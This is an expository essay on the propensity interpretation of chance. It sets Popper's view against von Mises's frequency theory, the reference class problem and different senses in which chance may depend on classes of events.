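# The propensity interpretation of chance and the dependence of chance on classes of events

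## Single events, classes of events and chance

In the philosophy of probability, chance is probability that exists in the world independently of anyone's beliefs. For example, a radium atom has some chance of decaying within the next thousand years. Philosophers disagree about what such a statement describes. Karl Popper proposed one answer, the propensity interpretation, in the 1950s after giving up an earlier view based on frequencies. On this interpretation, a chance is a physical tendency, a little like the fragility of a glass, and it is present even if the trial happens only once. Critics reply that chance cannot belong to one trial alone, because it depends on a class of events that includes the trial. "Depends on a class" can mean at least three different things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

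The word "probability" is also used for things other than chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes the objective concept from two others: the support that evidence gives to a claim (as when seismological data make a Californian earthquake probable), and a person's degree of confidence, which philosophers call credence. Knowing the chance of an event ought to affect a person's credence that it will happen.

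### One toss and many tosses

Suppose someone is about to toss a coin and a bystander says that the chance of heads is 1/2. If chance is objective, the truth of this remark could depend, roughly, on how such coins land over many tosses, or on facts about this coin and the way this person is about to toss it. It can't depend on the outcome of the toss, because heads and tails are each compatible with a chance of 1/2, and also with a chance of 1/3. Nor can it depend on how confident the bystander is, given that chance is objective.

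The relative frequency of heads in a class of coin tosses is the share that land heads, so 53 heads in 100 tosses give a relative frequency of 0.53. According to finite frequentism, the simplest frequency theory, the probability of heads is that relative frequency. The Victorian logician John Venn, writing about male and female births, concluded that "probability is nothing but that proportion". The theory is attractive because anyone who can count can work out a probability.

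The frequency theory has fairly obvious troubles, and the current revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* collects many of them. On this theory, a coin that nobody ever tosses has no probability of heads, although it has a diameter whether or not anyone measures it. If someone tosses a coin only once before melting it down, its probability of heads was 0 or 1, whatever its shape. A coin tossed an odd number of times in total cannot be fair. A fair coin can surely land heads nine times out of ten, and we would ordinarily call that misleading evidence about the probability, which makes no sense if the frequency and the probability are the same thing.

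Finite frequentism also assigns probabilities where there seem to be none. In a class made up of one person, the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle and Mount Everest, half the members are under seven feet tall. It would be odd to conclude that the person has a probability of 1/2 of being under seven feet tall.

### Von Mises's collective

The mathematician Richard von Mises tried to keep the link between chance and frequencies while excluding the accidents of short runs. His theory dates from 1919, and he stated it compactly in a 1940 lecture, *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*. Its central notion is the collective (*Kollektiv*), an infinite sequence of results x₁, x₂, x₃, … that meets two conditions.

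One requirement for a collective is convergence. Let n(A) be the number of times outcome A occurs in the first n results. As n grows without bound, the ratio n(A)/n must approach a limit, which is the probability of A in the collective.

The other condition is randomness. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ... has a limiting frequency of ones, 1/2, but nobody would take it for the record of a game of chance. A gambler who noticed the pattern could bet on a one after every zero and never lose. Von Mises rules out such sequences with the idea of a place selection, a rule for keeping or discarding the nth result based only on n and the earlier results. "Keep every result that follows a zero" is a place selection. Applied to the alternating sequence, it leaves only ones, which raises their frequency from 1/2 to 1. In a collective, no place selection that picks out an infinite subsequence may change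 the limiting frequency of any outcome. This means that gambling systems do not work, and von Mises took the long record of their failure as the empirical ground for the condition.

Randomness is also needed to derive the probability of successive results. Any theory of probability has to imply that if ones have probability p, then two ones in a row have probability p². In a collective, a share p of the results are ones. Selecting the results that come right after a one is a place selection, so the share of ones among them is still p. Hence a share p × p of all places hold a one followed by another one. In the alternating sequence this share is zero rather than 1/4, because a one is never followed by another one.

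The idea of a collective is mathematically consistent. Abraham Wald and A. H. Copeland showed that for any countable list of place selections, there are sequences that pass every test on the list. Alonzo Church later made the notion of a rule precise by requiring a recursive function, meaning a rule that a machine could carry out. It is less clear whether collectives describe anything real, since nobody tosses a coin forever. Von Mises answered that nobody meets an infinite straight line either, and infinite lines are still useful in geometry. I think most readers will grant the point about idealisation and still feel uneasy, because a finite run of tosses, however long, is compatible with any limit.

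The limit also depends on the order of the results. The limiting frequency of even numbers among the positive integers is 1/2 in their usual order, but 1/4 if they are listed as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on, with an even number in every fourth place. For coin tosses the order in time seems natural, but tosses can have other natural orders too.

### One man's death

Von Mises concluded from the theory that the phrase "probability of death" has "no meaning at all for us" when applied to a single man, even for someone who knows his state of health in detail. The probability belongs instead to a sequence, such as one recording a one for each man in a large group of healthy 40-year-olds who reaches his 41st birthday and a zero for each who does not. The frequency of zeros in this sequence is stable, and that frequency, idealised, is a probability of death.

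In *Critical Notices*, the Cambridge philosopher Broad (1937) noticed that von Mises had conflated two points. If "probability" means a limiting frequency in a collective, then by definition one man has no probability of dying, because one man is not a sequence. Von Mises, however, argued for this conclusion in another way. Mr Smith, who turned 40 in 1937, is an English man, an English human being and a European human being, and the survival statistics differ for all of these classes, so there is no clear reason why one of them should supply *his* probability. Narrowing the class doesn't solve the problem for long, because as we add that he is a Yorkshireman, an Etonian and a Plymouth Brother, he soon becomes its only known member and limiting frequencies no longer apply.

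Broad thought this argument much weaker than the definition. To accommodate it, someone who already attaches a meaning to the probability of a particular event need only state the data that the probability is relative to. They would say, for example, that Mr Smith has a certain probability of surviving relative only to the fact that he is an Englishman of 40. That seems right, but it leaves open whether Mr Smith also has a chance of surviving that is not relative to any description, as believers in single-case propensities hold.

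An event's reference class is the class in which someone places it in order to give it a probability. How to choose between rival reference classes is a large, separate problem. Von Mises readily accepted that the same event may belong to several collectives and have a different probability in each. His critics have pointed out that, because collectives are infinite, he should have considered "probability of death" as meaningless for a million men as for one.

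### General and single-case probability

The philosopher of physics Jenann Ismael (2011), in *A Modest Proposal About Chance*, draws a distinction that makes much of the dispute easier to follow. The probability that an arbitrary roll of two fair dice gives double sixes is a general probability. It relates one kind of event to another, its basic form is conditional, Pr(B/A), and it does not change with time. The probability that this roll, of these dice, today, gives double sixes is a single-case probability. It concerns one event at one time and place, involves no reference class, and can change from minute to minute.

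David Lewis, the American metaphysician, gives an example of how the chance of a single event changes over time. A visitor enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at each fork. At the entrance, the chance of reaching the centre by noon is 42%. By 11:30 the visitor has strayed into a bad region and the chance is 26%. By 11:45, after some luck, it is 78%. The visitor reaches the centre at 11:49, and from then on the chance is 100%. No general probability changes in this way. The probability of reaching the centre by noon *given* a start at the entrance at 11:00 is 42% throughout.

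Frequency theories are most naturally theories of general probability, and von Mises in effect denied that there is any other kind. Popper wanted single-case probabilities as well. Ismael lists three views about how the two are related: both are basic, general probabilities can be defined from single-case ones, or single-case probabilities can be defined from general ones. People who talk past each other about chance often hold different views on this question without noticing.

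Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, gives a short argument that single-case chance cannot be a frequency. Suppose that many tosses each have the same chance of heads, neither 0 nor 1. Then every possible frequency of heads has some chance of occurring. With ten fair tosses, the chance of exactly five heads is 252/1024, or about 25%, so there is about a 75% chance that the frequency will differ from 1/2. Since the frequency can differ from the chance of heads, the two are not the same thing. A frequency theorist will object, correctly, that Lewis assumes single-case chances at the outset. The argument shows that anyone who believes in single-case chances must deny that they are frequencies.

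### Dispositions and intrinsic properties

If a chance is not a frequency, it may be a feature of the coin and the toss. Even von Mises comes close to this view. In a passage Broad reports, he calls the probability of a six with a certain die a physical property of the die, of the same kind as its weight or thermal conductivity. Broad found the claim highly questionable, but a propensity theorist would consider it nearly right.

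A propensity is a kind of disposition. A fragile glass, for example, is disposed to break when someone strikes it. Striking is the stimulus and breaking is the manifestation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), nothing in an object's actual behaviour seems necessary for it to have a disposition. A glass that spends its whole existence in a padded box is still fragile. A propensity differs from fragility in that its stimulus does not guarantee its manifestation. Like fragility, and unlike a frequency, a propensity could belong to a coin that someone tosses only once or never.

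Von Mises's comparison of probability to weight slightly weakens the case for calling a die's propensity an intrinsic property, one that a thing has regardless of what anything distinct from it is like. Mass is the usual example of an intrinsic property, and being a widow is the usual example of an extrinsic one, since Xanthippe became a widow when Socrates died in prison, without any change in herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) quotes a test from Lewis, that perfect duplicates share their intrinsic properties but may differ in their extrinsic ones. A duplicate of Xanthippe with a living husband would not be a widow. Weight is also extrinsic by this test, because the same body weighs less on the Moon.

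In *What Chances Could Not Be*, Ismael (1996) argues against treating chances as intrinsic properties of the systems that have them, using a more exact test than the one above. Treating them this way is natural in quantum mechanics because, as Ismael observes, chances play the formal role there that the values of physical quantities play in classical physics.

### What a known chance should do to belief

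Whatever chances are, they ought to guide belief. Lewis made this precise with a questionnaire. Suppose you are sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads at noon, and you know nothing else relevant. You should then believe to degree 50% that it will land heads. Now suppose you learn that the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, and that duplicates of it land heads about 90% of the time, but you remain certain that the chance at noon is 50%. Your degree of belief should still be 50%, because the record matters only as evidence about the chance, and you have already made up your mind about that (perhaps unreasonably). But if it is now afternoon and a reliable witness tells you that the coin landed heads, you should be nearly certain that it did, whatever the chance was before noon.

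Evidence like the record of past tosses is admissible: it bears on the outcome only by bearing on the chance. The witness's report is inadmissible. Lewis's rule, the Principal Principle, covers the admissible cases:

C(A | ch(A) = x and E) = x

Here C is any reasonable initial credence function, meaning the degrees of belief someone could reasonably have before learning anything. A is a proposition such as "the coin lands heads at noon", ch(A) is its chance at a given time, and E is any evidence admissible at that time and compatible with the chance being x.

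The rule also applies when you are uncertain what the chance is. Suppose you give credence 27% to the chance of heads being 50%, 22% to its being 35%, and 51% to its being 80%. Your credence in heads should then be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80, or 62%.

The principle concerns single-case chance. A person deciding whether to bet on the noon toss needs a probability for that toss, and a limiting frequency in an endless sequence is not obviously that probability. Ismael says that general probabilities bear on credence only through their connection with single-case ones. This is much of the reason why so many people have felt that von Mises, who refused to speak of the probability of one man's death, did not answer their question.

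### Three ways to depend on a class

Lewis's questionnaire also illustrates how other trials can be evidence about the chance in a single trial. Eighty-six heads in 100 tosses, for example, are excellent evidence that a coin is biased. Everyone in this dispute can accept this, but the critics of propensity make the stronger claim that the class helps to make the chance what it is. This claim might be called "the collective nature of chance", though the term is not established and covers three different theses.

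*Dependence on a kind* is the thesis that a trial has a definite chance only as an instance of some type of trial. Suppose a commuter wants to know the chance that tomorrow's 8:15 train will be late. One in ten of all the line's trains runs late, one in five of its Monday trains, and one in three of its trains on frosty mornings, and tomorrow is a frosty Monday. According to the thesis, the commuter's question has no answer until someone specifies the type, however much data is available. The opposing view is that tomorrow's run is one physical situation with one chance of delay, and that all three statistics are imperfect evidence of that chance.

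*Dependence between trials* concerns combinations of outcomes. The chance of each outcome taken separately does not settle the chance of their occurring together. Broad's review has a homely case, the drawing of coloured counters from a bag. Put in two red counters and two white ones, and draw twice. Before the drawing starts, the chance of red is 1/2 for the first draw and 1/2 for the second, whether or not you put the first counter back. The joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination, is nevertheless different:

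| Outcome of the two draws | First counter goes back | First counter stays out |
|---|---|---|
| red, red | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| red, white | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| white, red | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| white, white | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Someone who knew only the chance of red on each draw could not tell which column was correct. Even the left-hand column, which multiplies the chances, relies on the draws being independent. For von Mises, their independence was an empirical fact that only a long series of observations could establish.

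*Dependence on the pattern* is the boldest of the three. It makes the value of a chance depend, at least in part, on how other trials turn out, including future ones. A basketball player's success rate for the season depends on throws in April as much as on throws in November. If the player's chance of scoring with a throw in November simply were the season's rate, slightly rounded, it would depend on the April throws too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* describes a view of this sort for coins, on which the chance of heads is the actual frequency rounded to a simple value. If a coin has had a modest number of tosses and its chance of heads is 1/2, then a million further heads in a row have a tiny but positive chance, (1/2)^1,000,000. Yet if they occurred, the frequency would be close to 1 and so, strangely, the chance would never have been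 1/2. Philosophers call such a course of events an undermining future.

These theses are separable, and a critic of Popper can adopt one without the others. Draws of counters from the bag are dependent trials, but a later draw does not change the chance of an earlier one. A trial might have its chance only as an instance of a type even if it were the type's only instance, so that there was no pattern. The theses are easy to confuse partly because von Mises held something like all three: a probability exists only relative to a collective, independence is a relation between collectives, and the value of a probability is the limiting frequency in the whole sequence.

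### Surroundings are not a class

A chance may also depend on physical surroundings, which is different from depending on a class of events. If a die has a lead weight hidden under one face, that face tends to land downwards because gravity pulls on the lead. In a weightless cabin the bias largely disappears, so the chance of a six is not intrinsic to the die. But this does not make the chance depend on other throws, a type of throw or a pattern of results. Gravity acts on this die during this throw, and would do so even if nobody ever threw a die again.

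Ordinary dispositions can also depend on things outside the object. In Sydney Shoemaker's example, a key that can open his front door loses that disposition when someone replaces the lock, though the key itself has not changed. One natural response is to assign the disposition to the key and lock together. Propensity theorists can likewise assign the chance to the whole chance set-up (the die with its thrower, the table and the gravitational field), to which it may be intrinsic even if it is extrinsic to the die. Lewis notes in passing that calling a coin fair is shorthand for a claim about the coin, tosser, landing surface, air and surroundings together.

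Enlarging the set-up deals easily with gravity, and it also works for the bag of counters. When the first counter stays out, its absence is a physical fact about the bag at the second draw, so anyone who counts the bag's contents as part of the set-up can explain the dependence between the draws without appealing to a class. It is much less clear that enlarging the set-up could remove a dependence on how someone classifies the trial. It cannot remove dependence on the pattern unless one stretches the "set-up" to include trials that have not happened yet.

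## Popper's propensities and what they belong to

Popper held a frequency theory for about twenty years, and in the 1930s he tried to repair von Mises's version of it. He changed his mind around 1953. *Karl Popper's Forgotten Role in the Quantum Debate* (Del Santo 2018) traces the change mainly to quantum physics, especially the two-slit experiment, which Popper could not explain realistically in terms of frequencies. His former pupil Paul Feyerabend read out Popper's paper on the new view at a symposium in Bristol in April 1957, which Popper did not attend. A second paper, in 1959, was mostly about another reason for the change, the flaws he had found in his own treatment of single events.

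Popper sets out the argument at length in *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1983), which he wrote mainly between 1951 and 1956. Eye trouble interrupted the proofreading, and the book did not appear for another quarter of a century, though the Bristol volume printed an extract from its central section. Popper says there that he objected to what the frequency theory implies about a single event. He considered the theory consistent, and he was not moved by the usual complaints about infinite sequences, which he thought Wald, Church and others had answered.

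### Two dice

Suppose long experience shows that a loaded die lands six in about 1/4 of throws. Someone throws it many times, but swaps in a fair die for two or three of the throws. What is the probability of a six on one of the throws of the fair die?

The probability of a six on a fair throw is surely 1/6. But on the frequency theory as Popper had held it, a single throw has a probability only as a member of a sequence, and that probability is the frequency of sixes in the sequence. Here the frequency is 1/4, and a few fair throws hardly alter it. In 10,000 throws, three of them fair, the expected number of sixes is 9,997 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/6 = 2,499.75, a frequency of 0.249975.

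The mixed sequence can satisfy both of von Mises's conditions for a collective, with a probability of 1/4 for a six. If the throws go on forever, the three fair throws don't change the limiting frequency, either in the whole sequence or in any infinite subsequence that a place selection picks out. A rule that picked out only the fair throws would leave a finite sequence, to which the randomness condition doesn't apply.

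The example is a problem for anyone who, like the younger Popper, wants to give a probability to a single throw, such as the third after nine o'clock, and to take the number from a sequence. Von Mises could have dismissed it, since he refused to give probabilities to single throws.

One possible response is that our special knowledge about the fair throws changes their probability. Popper replies with the example of a gambler who knows that a few of the throws are fair but not which ones. If he has to bet on a large number of throws, he can reasonably treat each as having a probability very close to 1/4. Yet he also knows that the probability is really 1/6 on a few of them, so "probability" can't here mean a sensible betting rate given what he knows. Lewis's rule for uncertain chances fits this example. Someone who is certain that exactly three of the 10,000 throws are fair, and has no idea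 which, should believe in a six on any particular throw to degree 0.249975, which is not the chance of a six on any of the throws.

Popper takes more seriously the reply he would once have given himself, that the fair throws also belong to another sequence, c, made up of throws with a fair die, in which the frequency of sixes is 1/6. Only three throws are in both c and the mixed sequence, b, and in three throws the frequency of sixes can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, but never 1/6. The 1/6 must therefore come from c as a whole, which consists almost entirely of throws that nobody has made. The three throws also belong just as much to b, and the only reason anyone would give for taking their probability from c instead is that they are made with a fair die.

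### From the sequence to its conditions

If a frequency theorist accepts this reason, they must restrict which sequences can supply probabilities. Every member of an admissible sequence must come from a repetition of the same conditions, which Popper calls the generating conditions. The mixed sequence b is then inadmissible because it comes from two dice. The loaded throws alone form an admissible sequence, and the fair throws belong to a possible sequence of throws all made under the fair die's conditions, where a six has probability 1/6.

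This seems a small change, and Popper thought that most frequency theorists had taken it for granted. In *Twenty-One Arguments Against Propensity Analyses of Probability*, Eagle (2004) finds much of the change already in von Mises, who held that the laws of collectives are based empirically on repeated experimental conditions. But Eagle notes that frequentists can treat this only as a rule of good practice, and can't explain why the rule is a good one.

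Popper argues that if the conditions determine which sequence counts toward a probability, then the probability is a property of those conditions. On this view, a throw can have a 1/6 chance of a six because of the way someone makes it, even if nobody ever makes another throw like it.

This step is rather quick. A school's admissions rule determines who its pupils are, and therefore their average height, but the average height is not a property of the rule. A frequency theorist could say that generating conditions likewise pick out a sequence, and that the probability is still a frequency in the sequence. But most of c doesn't exist. A school with three pupils has the average height of those three, whoever else it might have admitted. If the three fair throws are the only ones anyone ever makes, then 1/6 is at best the frequency that *would* appear in a longer run, and we can ask what makes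 this true. Popper answers that the conditions have a tendency to produce sequences with that frequency. Appleby, who prefers a Bayesian view of probability to any frequency theory, makes a related objection to von Mises in *Facts, Values and Quanta*. He argues that the limit that would result if someone tossed a coin for ever can't be an existing physical quantity when the tosses don't exist.

Popper objects to explaining chance by possibilities without tendencies, because a bare possibility never supports a prediction. The classical theory of probability used only possibilities, dividing the number of favourable cases by the number of equally possible ones. It is possible, for example, that an earthquake will tomorrow destroy all the houses between the 13th parallels north and south, and no others. People predict that this won't happen, but only because they think the possibility has a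 very small weight.

Popper then extends the point to larger probabilities. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences of n coin tosses, so if they are equally possible, each has a weight of 1/2ⁿ. For 20 tosses this is less than one in a million, which everyone takes to mean that a particular sequence will almost never occur. By Bernoulli's theorem, the share of these sequences in which about half the tosses are heads approaches 1 as n grows. So if weights close to 0 and 1 support predictions, a weight of 1/2 supports the prediction that a long run of tosses will almost certainly be about half heads. Popper concludes that we already treat weighted possibilities as tendencies to come about. The argument shows that the weights have to support predictions, but a frequency theorist could agree and say that they do so by being estimates of frequencies, so the case for tendencies rests mainly on the missing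 throws.

### Forces and frequencies

Popper expected his "positivist friends" to be horrified by propensities, because a tendency that nobody can observe looks like a new word for the frequencies it is supposed to explain. He replies that physics already contains something very similar in Newtonian forces, which nobody observes. Physicists observe accelerations and suppose that forces are responsible. Berkeley denounced forces as occult, but they turned out to be extremely useful. Popper likewise introduces propensities to explain observed frequencies, and he offers them as a physical (or perhaps metaphysical) hypothesis rather than as an account of what the word "probability" means.

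The comparison with forces is weaker for a single trial. The acceleration of one falling stone is good evidence of the force on it, but a single six is very poor evidence about whether the propensity for a six was 1/6 or 1/4. Popper writes p(a, b) = r for the hypothesis that conditions b produce a propensity of strength r to realise outcome a. To test this hypothesis, an experimenter has to keep b constant, run the trial many times and compare the frequency of a with r.

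For this to work, earlier trials must not affect later ones. Popper's example is a meter whose needle sticks because it needs oil, so that the second reading copies the first. When such after-effects matter, he treats the whole series of trials as a single experiment, and only starting the series again counts as a repetition.

Repeating an experiment doesn't change the propensity, which is one of Popper's reasons for thinking it objective. Suppose the first eight throws of a die are 3, 1, 5, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5. Someone who thinks probability measures our information has to lower the probabilities of a four and a six a little, since neither has come up. Popper would say that the chances are unchanged and that we have begun to measure them.

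Popper gives a rough formula for how many trials are enough to measure a propensity. For a trial with two outcomes and a small margin ε, 1/ε³ trials are more than enough to ensure that the probability is less than ε that the frequency will ever afterwards differ from the propensity by more than ε. With a margin of 1/1,000, that is a billion trials. A fair die can still land on six in every throw of a run, however long, so no finite frequency strictly contradicts a hypothesis about a propensity. As in any other statistical test, an experimenter has to decide how large a discrepancy to tolerate.

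Popper claims to explain what von Mises only postulated, that long sequences have stable frequencies and no exploitable order. If the trials are independent and each has the same propensity, both features follow mathematically for "almost all" infinite sequences, meaning a set of sequences with total probability 1. This is a real advantage, but the explanation assumes independence and uses probability again in the phrase "almost all".

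### Two slits

The example that mattered most to Popper comes from quantum mechanics. Electrons pass one at a time through a barrier with two slits, and a screen beyond it records where each one lands. With either slit open alone, the landing places form a broad patch. With both open, they form bands, and almost no electrons land in the dark bands, although some would land there if either slit were open alone. If each electron went through one slit and the other slit made no difference, the pattern with both open would be an average of the two single-slit patches.

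Quantum mechanics represents each route by an amplitude, a number with a size and a phase. With both slits open, the amplitudes ψ₁ and ψ₂ are added before squaring, so the chance of an electron landing at a given place is proportional to

|ψ₁ + ψ₂|² = |ψ₁|² + |ψ₂|² + 2|ψ₁||ψ₂| cos θ

where θ is the difference in phase. The first two terms correspond to the separate slits. The third can be negative, and if the amplitudes are equal in size and opposite in phase it cancels the other two. Since the bands build up even when the electrons go through singly, opening the second slit seems to change the chances for each electron.

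According to Popper, opening a slit changes the experimental arrangement, and the propensities change with it. In the 1959 paper, which Del Santo quotes, he wrote that the probabilities "must be 'physically real'" and must be relational properties of the physical situation. In *Realism and the Aim of Science* he goes further and calls the experiment something like a crucial test between propensities and a purely statistical interpretation. That seems too strong. A frequency theorist who admits only sequences from repeated conditions also distinguishes the sequence with one slit open from the sequence with both open, and has no reason to expect the same frequencies in each. Both theorists predict the same dots on the screen. The experiment is more persuasive as evidence about what chances belong to, because changing the barrier changes the chances without changing the electrons as they leave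 the source.

Critics have also used quantum mechanics against Popper, and Suárez (2004), in *On Quantum Propensities*, answers two of them. Peter Milne appealed to the two-slit experiment itself. It is an awkward case for anyone who believes, as Popper did, that each electron goes through one slit or the other. In that case the ordinary rules of probability require that, with both slits open,

P(x) = P(left) × P(x given left) + P(right) × P(x given right)

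where x is the electron's arrival at a particular place. In the middle of a dark band P(x) is zero, so both of the conditional chances must be zero as well. But an electron that goes through the left slit *can* land there if the right slit is shut. Popper can say that these are two arrangements with different propensities, which is consistent, but it doesn't explain how a slit that the electron never enters affects where it goes.

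Neal Grossman based his objection on the difference between mixtures and superpositions. One beam of electrons might be a mixture, in which half have spin up and half have spin down, and another a superposition, in which every electron is in the same state, an equal combination of up and down. A vertical detector finds half the electrons up in either beam. If the detector is turned on its side, at a suitable angle, the mixture still gives each result half the time, but the superposition gives the same result every time. The two beams evidently differed before anyone turned the detector, which suggests that the difference was in the electrons. Popper could answer that the source of the beam is part of the arrangement too.

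Suárez defends propensities differently, by arguing that a quantum system has them independently of the set-ups experimenters use to test them, and that only their manifestations depend on the set-up. If this works, it defends propensities by giving up Popper's view that they belong to the whole experimental set-up.

### What has the propensity?

Popper is clear that a propensity is not a property of the die or the penny. If a penny falls on soft sand or mud instead of a tennis court, it may come to rest on its edge, so the chances of heads and tails are both lower. He also doubts that anyone could calculate the chances for a loaded die from the position of the load alone, because they may depend on whether the die lands on steel, rubber or a velvet cushion. His comparison with Newtonian forces supports this view, since a force is a relation between at least two things.

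Describing Popper's propensity as an intrinsic property of an individual system is misleading, because "system" is ambiguous. Popper denied that propensity is an intrinsic property of a die or an electron, but the description may be correct if the system is the whole arrangement. He certainly thought that most of the universe could be left out of the arrangement, and gave a rainstorm in Borneo as an example of something that does not affect the chance of heads in London.

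The American philosopher Charles Peirce had come closer to treating chance as a property of the die. In 1910 he wrote of a die's "would-be", which, as Eagle reports, he compared to a person's habit. People keep their habits when they move from one room to another, so presumably a die would keep its would-be whether it was thrown on a tennis court or in mud. Eagle treats Peirce's idea as a forerunner of the propensity view but adds that the property belongs to the die, thrower and surface together. Von Mises also attributed the probability to the die, comparing it to the die's weight.

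Popper is unclear about what has the propensity. He names the generating conditions, the experimental arrangement and the "total objective situation", and in one place he makes the probability a property of the single event itself. One of his own examples shows that these are not all the same thing. A coin is repeatedly rolled down an uneven surface into a beaker. Each time, an onlooker measures its motion, calculates the result and announces it correctly just before the coin falls in. Popper says that this does not affect the propensity, because the propensity belongs to the set-up, and the specification of the set-up includes the uneven surface but not the exact way in which the coin starts to roll. The total situation on a particular occasion, however, does include the exact start. If the onlooker can calculate the result from it, the chance of heads would seem to be 0 or 1 if the total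 situation has the propensity, but 1/2 if the specified set-up has it.

A propensity can seem to have either too many possible bearers or none. A single throw can be a throw of this die, a throw of this die onto felt, and a left-handed throw of this die onto felt on a damp evening. Someone could repeat each of these kinds of throw, and each kind might have a different propensity. Eagle lists the apparatus, some part of the surroundings, and perhaps even the results of earlier trials among the things the generating conditions might include. Adding detail eventually stops helping, because a complete description of the occasion fits nothing else that ever happens and, for an ordinary die, probably leaves no chances except 0 and 1. Ascribing the propensity to the long sequence of throws doesn't help either if most of them never take place.

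Popper's test lets us leave out a further condition c if adding it to conditions b doesn't change the chance of outcome a, that is, if p(a, bc) = p(a, b). By this test, rain in Borneo and the colour of the thrower's shirt are irrelevant. But the test can't tell us which b to start from, because it already uses the chances that b produces. This difficulty is not necessarily fatal, since an ordinary disposition can raise the same question, such as whether the key opens the door or the key and lock do so together. It is more serious for propensities because the answer can change the probability.

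Popper also leaves some doubt about whether a propensity belongs to a particular arrangement or to a type. He often writes of a single set-up, but Eagle takes Popper's propensities to be properties of repeatable types of conditions, so that the same propensity is present in every instance. Popper sometimes describes a propensity as a tendency to produce a six on a particular throw, and sometimes as a disposition to produce a certain frequency if someone repeats the throw often enough. Eagle finds hints of all the later propensity theories in Popper's 1959 paper, including those on which propensities are manifested only in the long run.

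### An argument against propensities

Much of the criticism of single-case propensities can be put as a short argument:

1. A propensity belongs to the conditions of one trial.
2. Chance depends on a class of trials.
3. So chance is not propensity.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises as they stand, because something can belong to one thing and depend on another. Xanthippe's widowhood, for example, belonged to her but depended on Socrates. For the conclusion to follow, the first premise has to be that a propensity belongs to the conditions of one trial and depends on nothing outside them. Popper didn't quite say this, although he did say that an event could have a probability even if it occurred only once.

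The second premise is ambiguous in a worse way, since it could mean any of the three kinds of dependence on a class.

If the dependence of chance on classes means dependence on a kind of event, Popper supplied some of the evidence for it. He gave throws of a fair die a 1/6 chance of landing on a given face because of the kind of throws they were. He also held that the chance of throwing a two is 1/6 in an experimental arrangement where we consider every throw, and 1/3 in a different arrangement where we ignore the odd results. But ignoring odd results changes nothing physical, so the two arrangements could consist of the same throws and differ only in which ones we count. If all chances were like this, a particular throw would have no chance of its own until someone said what kind of trial it was. That would count against single-case propensities, but not obviously against propensities that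 belong to repeatable types of conditions. A defender of single-case propensities can also reply that a fair die differs physically from a loaded one whether or not anyone classifies its throws.

If the premise means that trials depend on one another, it is plainly true of some, such as draws from the bag when the first counter is not put back, or successive readings of the meter with the sticking needle. But the chance of the first reading could still be a propensity of the meter, and Popper would treat the two readings as one larger experiment with its own propensity.

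The conclusion follows directly only from dependence on the pattern. Appleby imagines a huge but finite region around us in which half of all radium-226 nuclei decay within 1,602 years, while in the whole infinite universe only one in ten does. If chance is the limiting frequency among all the nuclei, a nucleus on Earth has a 1/10 chance of decaying in that time. Nothing in its own condition or surroundings could give it that chance, so the chance can't be a propensity of Popper's kind. But Appleby offers this as an objection to infinite frequencies, and finds it more natural to say that radium has a different half-life elsewhere. A propensity theorist would agree, and would reject the premise unless there were a reason to believe it that didn't already assume a frequency theory.

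## Which conditions make two trials the same experiment

Suppose that of 10,000 men aged forty, 100 die within a year. Of the 2,000 smokers among them, 50 die, and of the 500 smokers who also run, 4 die. One of these runners wants to know his chance of dying during the year. As a man of forty his chance is 1%, as a smoker of forty it is 2.5%, and as a smoker of forty who runs it is 0.8%. An insurer who promises his family £100,000 and wants only to break even would have to charge £1,000, £2,500 or £800. (Four deaths are really too few to give a reliable figure, since a fifth would have raised the 0.8% to 1%, but we can pretend for now that the frequencies are exact probabilities.)

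The figures are consistent with one another. Among the 1,500 smokers who don't run there are 46 deaths, a rate of about 3.1%, and the rate for all smokers is the weighted average of the two groups:

0.025 = (500/2,000) × (4/500) + (1,500/2,000) × (46/1,500)

The figures contradict each other only if we take each to be *the* chance that this man dies, because he would then have three different chances of the same event at the same time. The figures also do not obviously approach a final value as we add detail. Smoking raises the man's chance above 1%, running lowers it below 1%, and a heart murmur might raise it again.

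Examples like this are the main support for the thesis that chance depends on how a case is classified. If the thesis is right, the man has no chance of dying until someone specifies what kind of man, or what kind of year, is in question. A tendency in his own situation would exist whether or not anyone classified him, so it seems his chance can't be such a tendency.

### One event, several set-ups

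Popper hoped to choose between sequences of trials by looking at the physical conditions that produce them. This works well for separating throws of a fair die from throws of a loaded one. It works less well for the chance that a forty-year-old man who smokes and runs will die within the year. His year belongs to the sequence for men of forty, the sequence for smokers of forty, and the sequence for smokers of forty who run. The conditions for all three recur, and each sequence has its own frequency of deaths.

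In *Remarks on the use of objective probabilities in Bell-CHSH inequalities*, Solis-Labastida, Hirsch and Gastelum (2022) make this objection to Popper's early view that the conditions that produce a single event determine its probability. The difficulty is easy to overlook in games of chance, perhaps because many of the extra details, such as which hand catches a coin, probably don't affect the chance.

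Referring to "the" generating conditions doesn't settle which conditions matter because, as Eagle points out, every possible set of conditions would produce a long run of some sort, with its own frequencies. Eagle adds that we can't find the relevant conditions by detecting the real propensity in some other way, since we can only detect a propensity through the same statistics it was supposed to help us choose between.

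Some propensity theorists can accept all this. *Varieties of propensity* (Gillies, 2000) defends a long-run theory, on which the three kinds of conditions can have three different propensities, just as a car has one fuel consumption in town and another on the motorway. But a particular drive through town uses a definite amount of petrol, and believers in single-case propensities think the runner's chance is definite in the same way.

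### Which value is true, and which to use

Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as an objection to frequency theories. Alan Hájek, on whose work Eagle draws, argues that versions of every major interpretation of probability face it. On the classical theory, for instance, the probability of two heads in two tosses depends on how we list the outcomes. It is 1/3 if we list no heads, one head and two heads, and 1/4 if we list heads-tails and tails-heads separately. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid 2018) observes that the classical theory gives no reason to prefer either list.

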